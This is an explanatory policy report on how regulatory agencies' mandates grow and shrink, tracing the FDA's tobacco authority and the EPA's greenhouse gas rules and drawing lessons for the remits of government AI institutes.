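# Mission creep and mandate narrowing in regulatory agencies, and what they suggest for AI institutes

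## What an agency's mandate is, and what AI institutes do

Governments give much of their technical work to agencies, which are specialised public bodies that approve medicines, examine banks, limit pollution or keep a country's standards of measurement. An agency's mandate, or remit, is the set of tasks, subjects and goals that a government formally assigns it. Few agencies keep their original mandate. The 1906 law behind the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dealt with adulterated food and mislabelled drugs, and Congress later added cosmetics, medical devices and tobacco. An agency's activity can also grow gradually beyond its original purpose without anyone deciding to give it a new one, as staff take on related problems one at a time. This is usually called mission creep. Mandate narrowing, the opposite process, is any reduction in what an agency may do or does in practice.

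Since 2023, several governments have founded AI institutes, which test advanced AI models and research their risks, and some have already revised their institutes' remits. The British and American institutes both began as "AI Safety Institutes" but have since changed their names, so this report calls them "the UK institute" and "the US institute". Governments have to decide whether an institute should cover a few dangers or many, and whether it should only test models or also make rules. Legislators have faced versions of both questions with older agencies for more than a century, and the record of those agencies is the best available evidence for answering them.

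### Where a mandate comes from

An agency's principal is whoever gives it tasks and can reward or punish it. Most agencies have more than one. A legislature writes the law and approves the budget, while a president or minister appoints the head and sets priorities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement laboratory and parent body of the US AI institute, is typical. Its fact sheet *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) lists congressional mandates, presidential executive orders, federal policies and the needs of industry and other agencies among the drivers of its AI work.

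A statute is the firmest source of a mandate. To repeal one in the United States, both chambers of Congress must pass a bill and the president must sign it, or two thirds of each chamber must override a veto. A British government with a secure majority can repeal one much faster. The same US requirements make a new statute hard to pass. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the US institute into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but a committee vote is an early stage.

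An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It needs no vote, and a later president can generally revoke or modify it just as easily (Congressional Research Service, *Executive Orders*). In 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush restored the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed it again in 2009. The same has happened in AI policy. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order, which had imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*). Agencies also follow orders unevenly. In September 2026 Trump directed all departments to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence",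 but some federal agencies were still using "AI" in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

Funding is a separate source of an agency's mandate. An appropriation is a law by which a legislature releases funds, usually for one year, so tasks that depend on it usually come up for renewal annually. Legislators can also attach conditions, including a ban on spending for a named activity, without changing the agency's statute. American law separates an appropriation from an authorisation, which only permits Congress to spend later. The bill on the US institute would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, whereas Congress appropriated up to $10 million for 2026. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called even the $20 million "insufficient" for the institute's responsibilities, Roll Call reported. He proposed $100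 million and then withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right figure. Imposed duties are new tasks that a legislature or government gives an agency, often without matching money.

Ministers can also set a remit by letter or statement. Some letters fill in details that a statute leaves open. The Bank of England Act 1998, for example, makes price stability an objective of the Bank, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer writes each year to specify the inflation rate that counts as stable. No act of Parliament defines the remit of the UK institute, officially the AI Security Institute and now part of the Cabinet Office. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament directed its staff towards "serious AI risks with security implications" and announced a new team on criminal misuse. A later minister could redirect them with another statement. The American commerce secretary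 has similar power over the US institute. In May 2026 NIST announced that it had renegotiated its existing agreements with AI companies to reflect the secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, so a change in political priorities directly changed the terms on which companies cooperate.

An agency's legal form is only a rough guide to how secure its mandate is. An agency with a strong statute can still lose its budget, and one set up only by a minister's decision may last for decades if no minister has a reason to end it.

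### The mandate and the working mission

An agency's working mission is what its staff treat as their main job, and it may be narrower or wider than the mandate. The two can easily diverge because mandates tend to list more tasks than the budget covers, so managers have to choose among them, and the people they hire have professional views about which tasks matter. An engineer and a lawyer working under the same statute, for example, will probably prioritize different tasks.

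The US institute has plenty of room for such choices. Its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, sets out six groups of tasks:

- help to write security guidelines and voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons;
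- compare American systems with those of adversaries and follow the international competition;
- look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- coordinate with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

The institute has $10 million a year for all of this, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. In November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also described a recent request that the institute's officials report informally to a White House office. Changes like these can alter an agency's daily work without changing its written mandate. To learn the agency's working mission, an outsider has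 to look at where staff time and money go, whom the managers hire and what the agency publishes.

### Four kinds of breadth

People who call a mandate "broad" may mean any of four things. Breadth of subjects is the range of harms or topics an agency covers. Breadth of goals is the number of aims it pursues, and these may conflict, as when an agency must both protect the public from an industry and help that industry grow. Breadth of functions is the range of work it does, such as research, inspection or prosecution. Breadth of clientele is the number of industries or firms it deals with.

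Suppose a country sets up a Battery Fire Office to reduce deaths from lithium battery fires. Its staff do research, write standards, inspect factories and issue fines, and they deal with carmakers, phone companies, airlines and bicycle shops. The office's mandate is narrow in subject and goals but broad in functions and clientele. If a minister also asks it to promote battery exports, its subject stays the same but it gains a second goal, which gives inspectors a new reason to pass batteries of doubtful safety.

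Evidence about one kind of breadth may not apply to another. Even if agencies with conflicting goals tend to neglect one of them, an agency with a single goal will not necessarily do badly because it studies ten harms.

### Three outcomes: expertise, capture and durability

Expertise is the knowledge and skill that an agency's staff can apply to its subjects, including the ability to check a firm's claims without relying on the firm. It shows in whether skilled people stay, whether outside specialists adopt the agency's methods and whether its tests find faults that companies had missed. These are better measures than headcounts, which are easy to find but count only an input. The UK institute does well on the last two, at least by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's account in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models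 before release, and note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, its open-source testing software.

Capture occurs when regulation or evaluation is steered towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. It is hard to observe, because an agency that agrees with a company may be right. One way to look for it is to compare an agency's decisions with what firms asked for and with what the evidence supported. Another is to check whether officials publish findings that embarrass a firm. Staff moves between agency and industry are weaker evidence, because they also supply expertise.

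Durability is whether an agency's organisation, function and capacity outlast changes of government. One can last without another. A new government may close an office and move its work elsewhere, or keep the office open while the specialists leave. To judge durability, one would check some years after a change of government whether the body still exists, whether anybody still does the work, and whether they have the people and money to do it properly.

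### What kind of body an AI institute is

Public bodies also differ in what they can make a company do. A regulator makes or enforces binding rules. FDA reviewers, for example, can keep a new drug off the American market. A supervisor also writes or enforces rules, and its staff examine firms continuously. Bank supervisors read confidential accounts, question managers, and often settle problems privately before any public penalty. A standards body publishes specifications and methods of measurement, which bind a firm only where a law or contract refers to them. Most of NIST's work is of this kind. An evaluator without enforcement powers tests products and reports the results, but relies on others to act on them.

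Many agencies combine these roles. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose work ABC News compared with AI testing, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. AI institutes mostly just test models, and they cannot require developers to provide them. The power to obtain evidence is separate from the power to order a remedy. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, can subpoena records but cannot force an airline to follow its recommendations. The UK institute has neither power. It "is not a regulator" (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026), and voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release or action when official and company safety assessments differ. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which enforces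 the EU's AI Act and so has a far broader and stronger mandate than the British, American and Japanese institutes had when they began (Iyer, *From Safety to Innovation*, 2024).

An AI institute's main work is evaluating models. Researchers test whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, try to break its safeguards, and study how it behaves with little human oversight. They also look for remedies, contribute to standards and share methods with other governments. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, tests models both before and after launch and also lists research on how AI might influence people's views. A good result does not certify that a model is safe, as Kore and Dhawan point out in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British founding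 document, argued for doing this work inside government because developers' own safety research follows no common standard and tests bearing on national security require very sensitive knowledge. Yet institutes mostly depend on developers' consent for access to models, because few legislatures have required it. Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. It lets companies volunteer access up to 30 days before wider release, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Britain also lacks jurisdiction over most developers of the leading models, which have their headquarters in the United States or China. Consent can also lapse for reasons outside an institute's control. Cavanaugh and Camilleri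 write that in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and that access resumed only after 17 days.

People disagree about how broad an AI institute's remit should be, and they often mean different kinds of breadth. Some are concerned with the subjects it covers. Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos objected when the UK institute's scope came to exclude bias, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, warned that "a whole range of harms" might go unaddressed; Kore and Dhawan quote both. Iyer reports that other critics fear a focus on safety hinders innovation, or that institutes duplicate the work of existing bodies. Others are concerned with an institute's functions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade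 Committee counts the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK institute to help build a private market in AI testing, though they concede this would take a political decision to widen its mandate. They would keep it out of research funding and public-sector deployment for fear of overstretching its technical staff. A remit can also be broad in its goals, as in the United States, where the same small staff must test commercial systems for dangers, serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in government and resist foreign regulation. Even an institute whose only goal is safety has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it needs to see, and Iyer reports fears that this could lead to capture.

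## Mission creep: how agencies come to do more than they were set up to do

### A phrase from Somalia

The phrase "mission creep" comes from reporting on the American military operation in Somalia. President George H. W. Bush sent troops there in December 1992 to protect food deliveries, which he called a "limited objective", according to *Mission Creep* (2025), an article on Military.com. Within months they were hunting a militia leader, Mohamed Farrah Aidid, and in October 1993 eighteen American soldiers died in the Battle of Mogadishu. Jim Hoagland, a Washington Post columnist, had used the phrase in April 1993, and his July column was headlined "Beware 'Mission Creep' in Somalia". When American troops were in Haiti a year later, the Los Angeles Times' *Haiti Clashes Raise 'Mission Creep' Fear* (1994) defined the term as an "unconscious expansion" of their basic role. A diplomat interviewed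 for ADST, an archive of diplomats' oral histories, described it as "one mission sliding into another".

Somalia fits these descriptions only loosely. In March 1993 the UN Security Council voted to widen the mandate to include disarming the militias. In June, after gunmen killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers, it voted again to authorise arrests. Both decisions were public and deliberate, although the role of American troops in the manhunt received much less debate. People still use "mission creep" to describe almost any growth they regret.

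In the stricter sense, the term covers only gradual growth that nobody decided on. For example, staff at the imaginary Battery Fire Office advise a landlord on where tenants should charge their scooters, write a guide to wiring, and then start answering questions about fire doors. After ten years, half of them work on building safety, although no minister decided that they should.

Other kinds of growth can look like mission creep from outside. If parliament passes a law that adds gas boilers to the office's remit, it has expanded the mandate openly, however large the change. If it orders the office to inspect every repair shop but pays for no inspectors, it has imposed a duty. The US Congress did something close to this in 2011, when it required the FDA to inspect food plants more often and then funded only part of the cost. The office's lawyers might also conclude that a law written for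 phone and car batteries covers large home batteries that store solar power. Applying an old law to a new problem in this way is a deliberate choice that a court can review.

The remedies differ too. Money can fix an unfunded duty, and a judge or legislature can settle a disputed reading of a statute. Somebody has to notice mission creep before anyone can correct it.

### Why agencies take on work, and why they refuse it

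The economist William Niskanen gave the best-known explanation of agency growth in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that the head of an agency wants the largest possible budget, because pay, prestige and power tend to rise with it. The legislature knows how much it values the agency's work but not what the work costs, and it has no other supplier. The agency head can therefore offer to do a large amount of work at the highest price the legislature will accept.

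In Niskanen's simplest model, the legislature will pay up to *aQ − bQ²* for a quantity of work *Q*, and the work costs *cQ + dQ²*. The gap between value and cost is widest at *Q = (a − c)/2(b + d)*. The agency head keeps expanding until the budget just covers the cost, at *Q = (a − c)/(b + d)*, which is twice as much. (If the legislature's willingness to pay peaks earlier, the agency stops at the peak.) If *a* is 100, *c* is 20, and *b* and *d* are both 1, the best quantity is 20 units, which are worth 1,600 and cost 800. The agency supplies 40 units, which are worth 2,400 and cost 2,400, so the public gains nothing overall.

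The model implies that managers will welcome any task whose budget covers its cost, but its assumption about their motives is doubtful. In a 1989 comparison of US federal agencies, Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found little link between an agency's growth and its employees' salaries. Niskanen himself conceded in 1991 that managers more plausibly want a large discretionary budget, meaning the money left over after the required work is done. A manager with that aim might prefer a small agency with money left over to a large one with none.

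The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that most agency heads care more about autonomy than about size. He used "autonomy" to mean, roughly, having a task that no other agency disputes and a staff who agree on how to do it. Growth can threaten both, so Wilson expected managers to look for work that nobody else does and to defend their existing work from rivals. He also expected them to avoid joint ventures, tasks far from the agency's core, and anything that would bring hostile or divided constituencies.

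Agencies sometimes refuse new work, which Wilson's account explains better than Niskanen's. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for almost half a century, resisted taking over the enforcement of drug laws, although the work would have brought him agents and money. He feared that drug dealers would bribe his staff. In the early 1980s the FDA declined a request from prisoners on death row to act against the use of unapproved drugs in lethal injections, and in 1985 the Supreme Court ruled that judges generally cannot review such a refusal. The FDA's refusal is weaker evidence against Niskanen, because the task came with no budget. In 2003 the EPA denied that it could regulate greenhouse gases, but that is weaker evidence still, because the president's appointees made the choice.

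A third explanation is that agencies protect their reputations. In *Reputation and Power*, a history of the FDA's regulation of medicines, Carpenter (2010) treats the agency's reputation as the main source of its power and a limit on that power. An essay on the book in Asterisk lists several audiences for this reputation: a public that admired the FDA, a Congress that respected it, drug companies that feared it and scientists who broadly accepted its judgement. On this view, managers consider whether these audiences would blame them more for staying out of a problem or for handling it badly.

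Maor (2010), in *Organizational reputation and jurisdictional claims*, used this idea to predict that an agency is most likely to publicly claim authority over a new technology when its reputation is at stake. This tends to happen when the agency learns that the harm may be more serious than it had thought, when a rival regulator tries to claim the field, or when a rival fails to act despite an official duty to do so. Maor found support in the FDA's claims over gene therapy, complex laboratory tests, human tissue transplants and human cloning. After the physicist Richard Seed announced in January 1998 that he would clone people, FDA officials asserted their authority within weeks. But the FDA eventually claimed authority in all four cases, so they are weak evidence of how often a threatened agency stays quiet.

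There is also statistical evidence that reputation affects the FDA's behaviour. Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2013), in *The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement*, studied how long two of its drug divisions took to decide on warning letters. Nearly all criticism of these divisions was that they enforced too little. When press coverage of the agency's consumer protection work became more positive, the divisions decided more slowly. The study concerns the pace of existing work, though, and an agency might respond differently when deciding whether to take on a new industry.

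Suppose a legislature offers an agency a well-funded job policing an unpopular but powerful industry. Niskanen would expect the agency to accept. Wilson would expect it to hesitate, because the industry's allies would turn against it. Under the reputational account, the agency's answer can change as the public learns more about the harm and starts to ask why nobody is dealing with it.

### Tobacco: eighty years of refusal

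The FDA's handling of tobacco is a hard case for all three explanations. The 1906 law defined a drug largely by its intended use against disease. In 1914 the Bureau of Chemistry, the FDA's predecessor, decided that tobacco sold for smoking or chewing was not a drug unless the seller made medical claims for it. In 1938 Congress widened the definition to include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Nicotine does affect the body, but the FDA kept its old position. In the 1950s it left ordinary brands alone but seized Fairfax cigarettes, promoted as a protection against respiratory disease, and Trim cigarettes, promoted as a slimming aid.

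The surgeon general's 1964 report, which identified smoking as a cause of lung cancer, did not change this. In 1972 Commissioner Charles Edwards told a Senate committee that if cigarettes were drugs they would have to be taken off the market, since nobody could prove them safe. In 1977 the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health petitioned the FDA to act, and the agency refused. An appeals court upheld the refusal in 1980 but added that the agency could change its mind.

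The FDA's behavior in these decades was the opposite of creep. Budget-seeking does not easily explain it, because regulating one of the country's largest consumer industries would have justified many new staff. Wilson's account explains it better. Tobacco had strong defenders in Congress, where the agriculture subcommittees handled the FDA's budget, and the only obvious legal remedy was a ban that hardly anyone in government wanted. The FDA's reputation was also fairly safe as long as most people did not expect it to deal with cigarettes.

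### The 1996 rule

David Kessler, who became commissioner in 1990, reopened the question. In 1994 his staff began interviewing former tobacco employees and collecting company documents. They learned that manufacturers had studied nicotine's effects for decades and controlled the dose in their products. One firm, Brown & Williamson, had developed a tobacco plant with about twice the usual nicotine. The FDA proposed a rule in August 1995, received more than 700,000 comments and issued the final version a year later.

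The FDA's legal argument relied on the 1938 definition. Nicotine is addictive, and it can stimulate, sedate and suppress appetite, so it affects the functions of the body. It was harder to show that manufacturers intended these effects, since they advertised only taste and pleasure. The FDA used three kinds of evidence: any reasonable manufacturer would foresee that people would use the product to satisfy an addiction, most users did so, and the companies' own research and design choices showed that they knew this. The FDA concluded that nicotine was a drug and that a cigarette was a device for delivering it. It relied mainly on its powers over devices because these allowed it to restrict sales without banning the product. The rule prohibited sales to anyone under 18, removed most vending machines and limited advertising that children would see.

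The FDA was openly applying an old law to new evidence, so this was not creep, though critics could fairly call it a power grab. The agency announced the change, explained it at length and took comments, and President Clinton publicly backed it. The timing fits Maor's first condition, since the FDA acted after learning something new about the harm. The timing also depended heavily on one determined commissioner, and the three theories explain little about the role of individuals.

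### *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*

The tobacco companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court struck down the rule by five votes to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, accepted that tobacco was perhaps the greatest single threat to public health in the United States. But she reasoned that the FDA would have to ban cigarettes, because it had found them deadly and its statute allows a device on the market only with reasonable assurance that it is safe. Congress, however, had passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965, covering matters such as labels and advertising, and in all of them it had assumed that sales would continue. O'Connor concluded that cigarettes "simply do not fit" the FDA's statute.

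The majority gave great weight to the agency's earlier denials. Congress had passed those six laws while the FDA repeatedly said it had no authority, and O'Connor read them as endorsing that position. She also doubted that Congress would hand over a decision of such economic and political importance "in so cryptic a fashion". The Court has since built on this reasoning to restrict other agencies.

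Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the law's words plainly cover nicotine and that its purpose is to protect health. He said the FDA did not have to impose a ban and could choose a milder remedy if it reasonably decided that a sudden ban would do more harm by driving addicted smokers to a black market. He considered the later laws weak evidence of what Congress intended, because Congress had rejected bills to deny the FDA authority as well as bills to grant it. Breyer also thought that an agency may change its position when the evidence or the administration changes, and that voters would hold the president responsible for such a visible decision.

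The two sides disagreed mainly about who must make the decision for an agency to enter a new field. Breyer thought an open decision by the agency and an accountable president was enough if the words of the statute allowed it, while O'Connor thought a step this large needed Congress. Breyer's reading of the definition is better on its own, but O'Connor had a strong point about the rest of the statute, which Congress had designed for products that can be safe. In practice, an agency that denies having a power may have trouble claiming it later. The FDA's refusals had kept it out of a political fight for decades, and the Court then used them as evidence against it.

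### A law, a centre and a source of money

Congress gave the FDA the missing authority in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported. The law put tobacco in its own chapter, outside the rules for drugs and devices. A new product must be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", but it need not be safe. The law also bars the FDA from banning all cigarettes or reducing their nicotine to zero, which removed the contradiction that O'Connor had found. It directed the agency to set up a Center for Tobacco Products to carry out the act, according to an FDA report to Congress.

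Manufacturers and importers pay for the centre through fees. The law set the total at $85 million for 2009, rising to $712 million by 2019, with no increase after that, even for inflation. The FDA may spend this money only on tobacco, and may not spend its other funds on tobacco. Congress thus expanded the agency's work openly, by statute, without making drug and food review subsidise it. Convenience Store News reported that the centre grew from 426 employees in 2013 to more than 1,100 in 2022.

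The trouble came with e-cigarettes, which barely existed when Congress was drafting the 2009 law. The FDA first tried to block imports of them as unapproved drug devices. The company behind the NJOY brand sued, and in 2010 an appeals court ruled that the agency had to treat e-cigarettes as tobacco products unless the seller made therapeutic claims. The law let the FDA extend its new powers to other tobacco products by issuing a "deeming" rule, and in 2016 the agency issued one covering all of the remaining products. Manufacturers now needed FDA permission for products already on sale. In 2017 the agency postponed the deadline for applying, but a federal court overturned the delay, and the new deadline fell in September 2020.

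According to *Tobacco Products*, a September 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the FDA received just over 1,000 applications in 2018 and 2019 combined, and more than 25 million in 2020 and 2021. Reviews completed between 2018 and 2025 took 507 days on average, though the law allows only 180. Two subsidiaries of the tobacco company Altria (2026) allege in a lawsuit that the agency has never met this limit. One is NJOY, whose brand helped bring e-cigarettes under the law.

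The word "creep" fits this part of the history best, if it fits at all. Congress created the centre mainly with cigarettes in mind, but a decade later most of its paperwork came from e-cigarettes. The centre's working mission changed gradually, and nobody seems to have planned for the size of the change. Even so, the legal steps were public, and Congress had expressly allowed for the 2016 rule. In 2022 Congress itself extended the law to products made with synthetic nicotine, which some firms had adopted to escape it. That addition is more accurately called an "imposed duty", because Congress provided no new fees for those products.

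### What the money did not secure

The 2009 law did settle the question of the FDA's authority. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the agency over its refusal to authorise flavoured vapes. The case concerned how the FDA had reached its decision, and its power to make that decision was no longer in doubt.

The funding has worked less well, because Congress tied the fees to the products of 2009. Cigarette makers pay them, but The Examination reported in 2025 that companies pay nothing on e-cigarettes. The centre's workload can therefore grow by millions of applications while its income stays fixed. The health department has asked Congress to extend the fees to e-cigarettes. The delays had other causes too. GAO blamed poor-quality applications, and found that the FDA's data system could not track the steps of scientific review.

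The fees did not protect the staff either. On 1 April 2025, the day before the Supreme Court's ruling, the health department placed the centre's director, Brian King, on leave as part of mass layoffs. It offered him a post at the Indian Health Service, according to PBS. Dozens of employees lost their jobs, including everyone in two offices that drafted regulations and set policy, Newsday reported. Industry fees paid their salaries, so the usual argument about saving taxpayers' money hardly applied.

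The centre kept working after the layoffs. Bret Koplow, who replaced King, told an industry conference in April 2026 that the centre had cut its backlog by about 70% in a year, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Tobacco Chief Highlights Progress, Challenges in Product Reviews and Enforcement* (2026). By then it had reviewed about 27 million applications and authorised only a few. Rule-making also continued, and in June the FDA (2026) proposed a new rule on foreign manufacturers.

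But control over policy had shifted. In May 2026 the agency published guidance that lets companies launch some vapes and nicotine pouches before it has fully vetted them. Two staff members told the Associated Press that some of the officials who enforce the vaping rules learned of the guidance only the night before (*FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches*, 2026). The FDA skipped the usual public comment period. The guidance followed months of complaints about Commissioner Marty Makary from industry lobbyists close to the White House, and Makary resigned soon after it was published. *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) reported that current and former officials expected hundreds more products to reach the market.

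The same month, the FDA authorised fruit-flavoured vapes for the first time, made by the company Glas. The agency had long held that such flavours appeal to children, so products that use them must offer adults an extra benefit. *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) described an internal memo showing that the mango and blueberry versions had not helped smokers significantly more than tobacco flavour. The reviewers waived the requirement because users must unlock each device, which they thought would keep young people away. That may be a reasonable judgement about the lock, but it clearly broke with the standard the agency had applied to earlier flavoured products.

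By the autumn, public health groups were challenging the FDA's May guidance in court as too lax, and Altria's subsidiaries were suing the agency over its slow reviews. Two medical societies supported the public health groups' challenge, according to the American Thoracic Society's *ATS & CHEST File Joint Amicus Brief*. On 28 September the FDA (2026) announced that it would consider changing its review system for new tobacco products, and cited the industry's lawsuit as one of the factors.

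## Mandate narrowing: how a remit shrinks

An agency's remit can shrink even when its statute stays the same, as it did in the 2025 layoffs at the FDA's tobacco centre.

### Five routes

Suppose a government wants the imaginary Battery Fire Office to stop dealing with electric scooters. Parliament could remove scooters from the office's statute, or it could attach a short provision, called a rider, to a larger bill to forbid the office to spend money on them. Scooter importers could persuade a court that the statute never covered vehicles. A new director could adopt the same reading without a court ruling. The director could also leave posts in the scooter team empty as people resign, without any change to the statute.

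| Route | Who can use it | How visible it is | How hard it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the statute | The legislature | High, because bills and votes are public | Hard in the United States, easier for a British government with a majority |
| Budget rider | The legislature, through a spending law | Low, often one sentence among hundreds of pages | Easy on paper, since it usually lapses after a year, but legislators tend to copy it into the next bill |
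| Court ruling | Judges, once somebody sues | High, with published reasons | Hard, because it takes a new statute or a later court |
| Reinterpretation | The agency's leaders, often on a president's or minister's instructions | High for a formal rule, low for an internal memo | Fairly easy for the next leaders, unless a court has endorsed the new reading |
| Loss of staff or money | Legislators, ministers or the agency's managers | Low, because the law stays the same | Money can return within a year, but experienced staff may take many years to replace |

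Visibility matters partly because opponents of narrowing can challenge a formal rule in court but usually cannot sue over a vacancy. People who want to shrink an agency's remit can also switch routes when one is blocked, as American opponents of climate regulation did for more than fifteen years.

### How the EPA gained authority over greenhouse gases

Section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit an air pollutant from new vehicles once the agency decides both that the pollution is reasonably likely to endanger public health or welfare and that vehicle emissions cause or contribute to it. This decision is called an endangerment finding.

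That section of the act does not mention climate change, and the EPA's lawyers disagreed about whether it applied. In 1998 the agency's general counsel advised that carbon dioxide was within its powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026). Nineteen organisations then petitioned for limits on greenhouse gases from cars. The EPA refused in 2003, under a new president, after its general counsel had reached the opposite conclusion.

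The EPA's refusal drew on the Supreme Court's tobacco decision from three years earlier. The agency argued that Congress would not have given it authority over such an important question without saying so, and that the act concerned local pollution. It added that regulating cars would be unwise even if the law allowed it. Massachusetts and eleven other states sued.

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected all of these arguments, five to four. The act defines an air pollutant to include any physical or chemical substance that enters the outdoor air, and the majority had "little trouble" concluding that this covers carbon dioxide. It thought the tobacco case was different because the EPA could set moderate standards without banning anything, and Congress had passed no laws that conflicted with the EPA's authority. Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, would have deferred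 to the agency's narrower reading.

The majority also limited the reasons an agency could give for doing nothing. The EPA had listed policy objections, such as the inefficiency of tackling a global problem piece by piece. The Court held that these were irrelevant because the statute required a scientific judgement about danger. The ruling made it hard for the EPA to refuse to regulate without scientific grounds, though it did not order the agency to regulate.

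In December 2009, the EPA found that six greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare, through effects such as deadlier heatwaves, worse ozone pollution and rising seas. It also calculated that American vehicles produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2005, and 23% of the country's own. The first limits for cars followed in 2010. A federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the decision.

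Opponents in Congress tried to undo the finding by statute. They introduced resolutions against it in 2009 and 2010, and later introduced bills to remove greenhouse gases from the act's definition of a pollutant. They also proposed a ban on spending to implement the finding. The Congressional Research Service reports that none of these became law. Bills to write the EPA's authority into the act also failed.

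### How the Supreme Court narrowed it

Opponents had more success in the courts. After the 2009 finding, the EPA concluded that greenhouse gases also counted under a separate programme that requires large industrial sites to obtain permits. Congress had set the threshold for that programme at 100 or 250 tons of pollution a year. This works for soot, but even a hotel or office building can emit that much carbon dioxide. The EPA estimated that applications for construction permits would rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000. To avoid this, it raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to as much as 100,000 tons.

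In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Court ruled that an agency cannot rewrite a number in a statute. If the literal reading produced absurd results, "air pollutant" had to mean something narrower in this part of the act. The Court also said it expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency takes on such a "transformative expansion" of its power. But it let the EPA limit greenhouse gases at sites that already needed permits for other pollutants, and it called the vehicle standards a "modest step".

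The EPA's 2015 Clean Power Plan based its emission limits for power plants partly on "generation shifting", which meant moving electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the agency could not do this. The Court relied on what is now known as the major questions doctrine. In "extraordinary cases", where an agency claims a new power of great economic and political importance, it must point to clear authorisation from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the statute.

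Supporters of the doctrine share O'Connor's view in the tobacco case that Congress must authorize a step this large. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that Congress often chooses broad words so that experts can respond to problems it did not foresee. The majority in *Massachusetts* had said much the same about the Clean Air Act. The doctrine also makes outcomes harder to predict, because judges must decide which questions count as major.

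Both rulings restricted how the EPA could regulate. Neither questioned whether it could regulate greenhouse gases at all.

### The repeal of the endangerment finding

President Trump ordered a review of the finding on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The EPA proposed repealing it that August and did so on 12 February 2026, along with every greenhouse gas standard for road vehicles. The agency narrowed its mandate by reinterpreting section 202(a), which Congress had not changed.

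The EPA now argues that the section covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. It also argues that it should have considered only emissions from new American vehicles, whose effect it calls trivial. By its modelling, these emissions would add 0.037°C of warming and 1.4 cm of sea-level rise by 2100, so the EPA says regulating them would be expensive and futile. It also invokes the major questions doctrine, arguing that Congress never clearly gave it the power.

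*Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026), a Harvard analysis critical of the repeal, responds that the Court has already rejected most of this. The EPA made a similar argument about local pollution in 2003. The *Massachusetts* majority called American vehicle emissions "meaningful" and said that agencies usually reduce large problems bit by bit. It also treated the danger of a pollutant and the design of a rule as separate questions, which the EPA now merges. The major questions case, *West Virginia*, was about a method of regulation, which comes after the finding.

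The EPA's best reply is that the 2014 ruling allows "air pollutant" to mean different things in different parts of the act. But that ruling expressly contrasted the permit programme with vehicle standards, so it helps the EPA less than it first appears. The challengers have the stronger case on precedent, but the Court's membership is less favourable to them. *From Massachusetts to Major Questions*, a Georgetown law article, notes that none of the five justices in the *Massachusetts* majority still serves, while three of the four dissenters do.

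The agency at first also made a scientific argument. Its proposal drew on a report by five outside scientists whom the Department of Energy had recruited to criticise mainstream climate research. The National Academies of Sciences and a group of 85 climate scientists disputed the proposal's evidence, and a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on open advisory committees. The agency dropped the scientific argument from the final rule. This probably made the repeal easier to defend, but it also made the outcome of the case more important, because the case now depends mainly on what the law permits.

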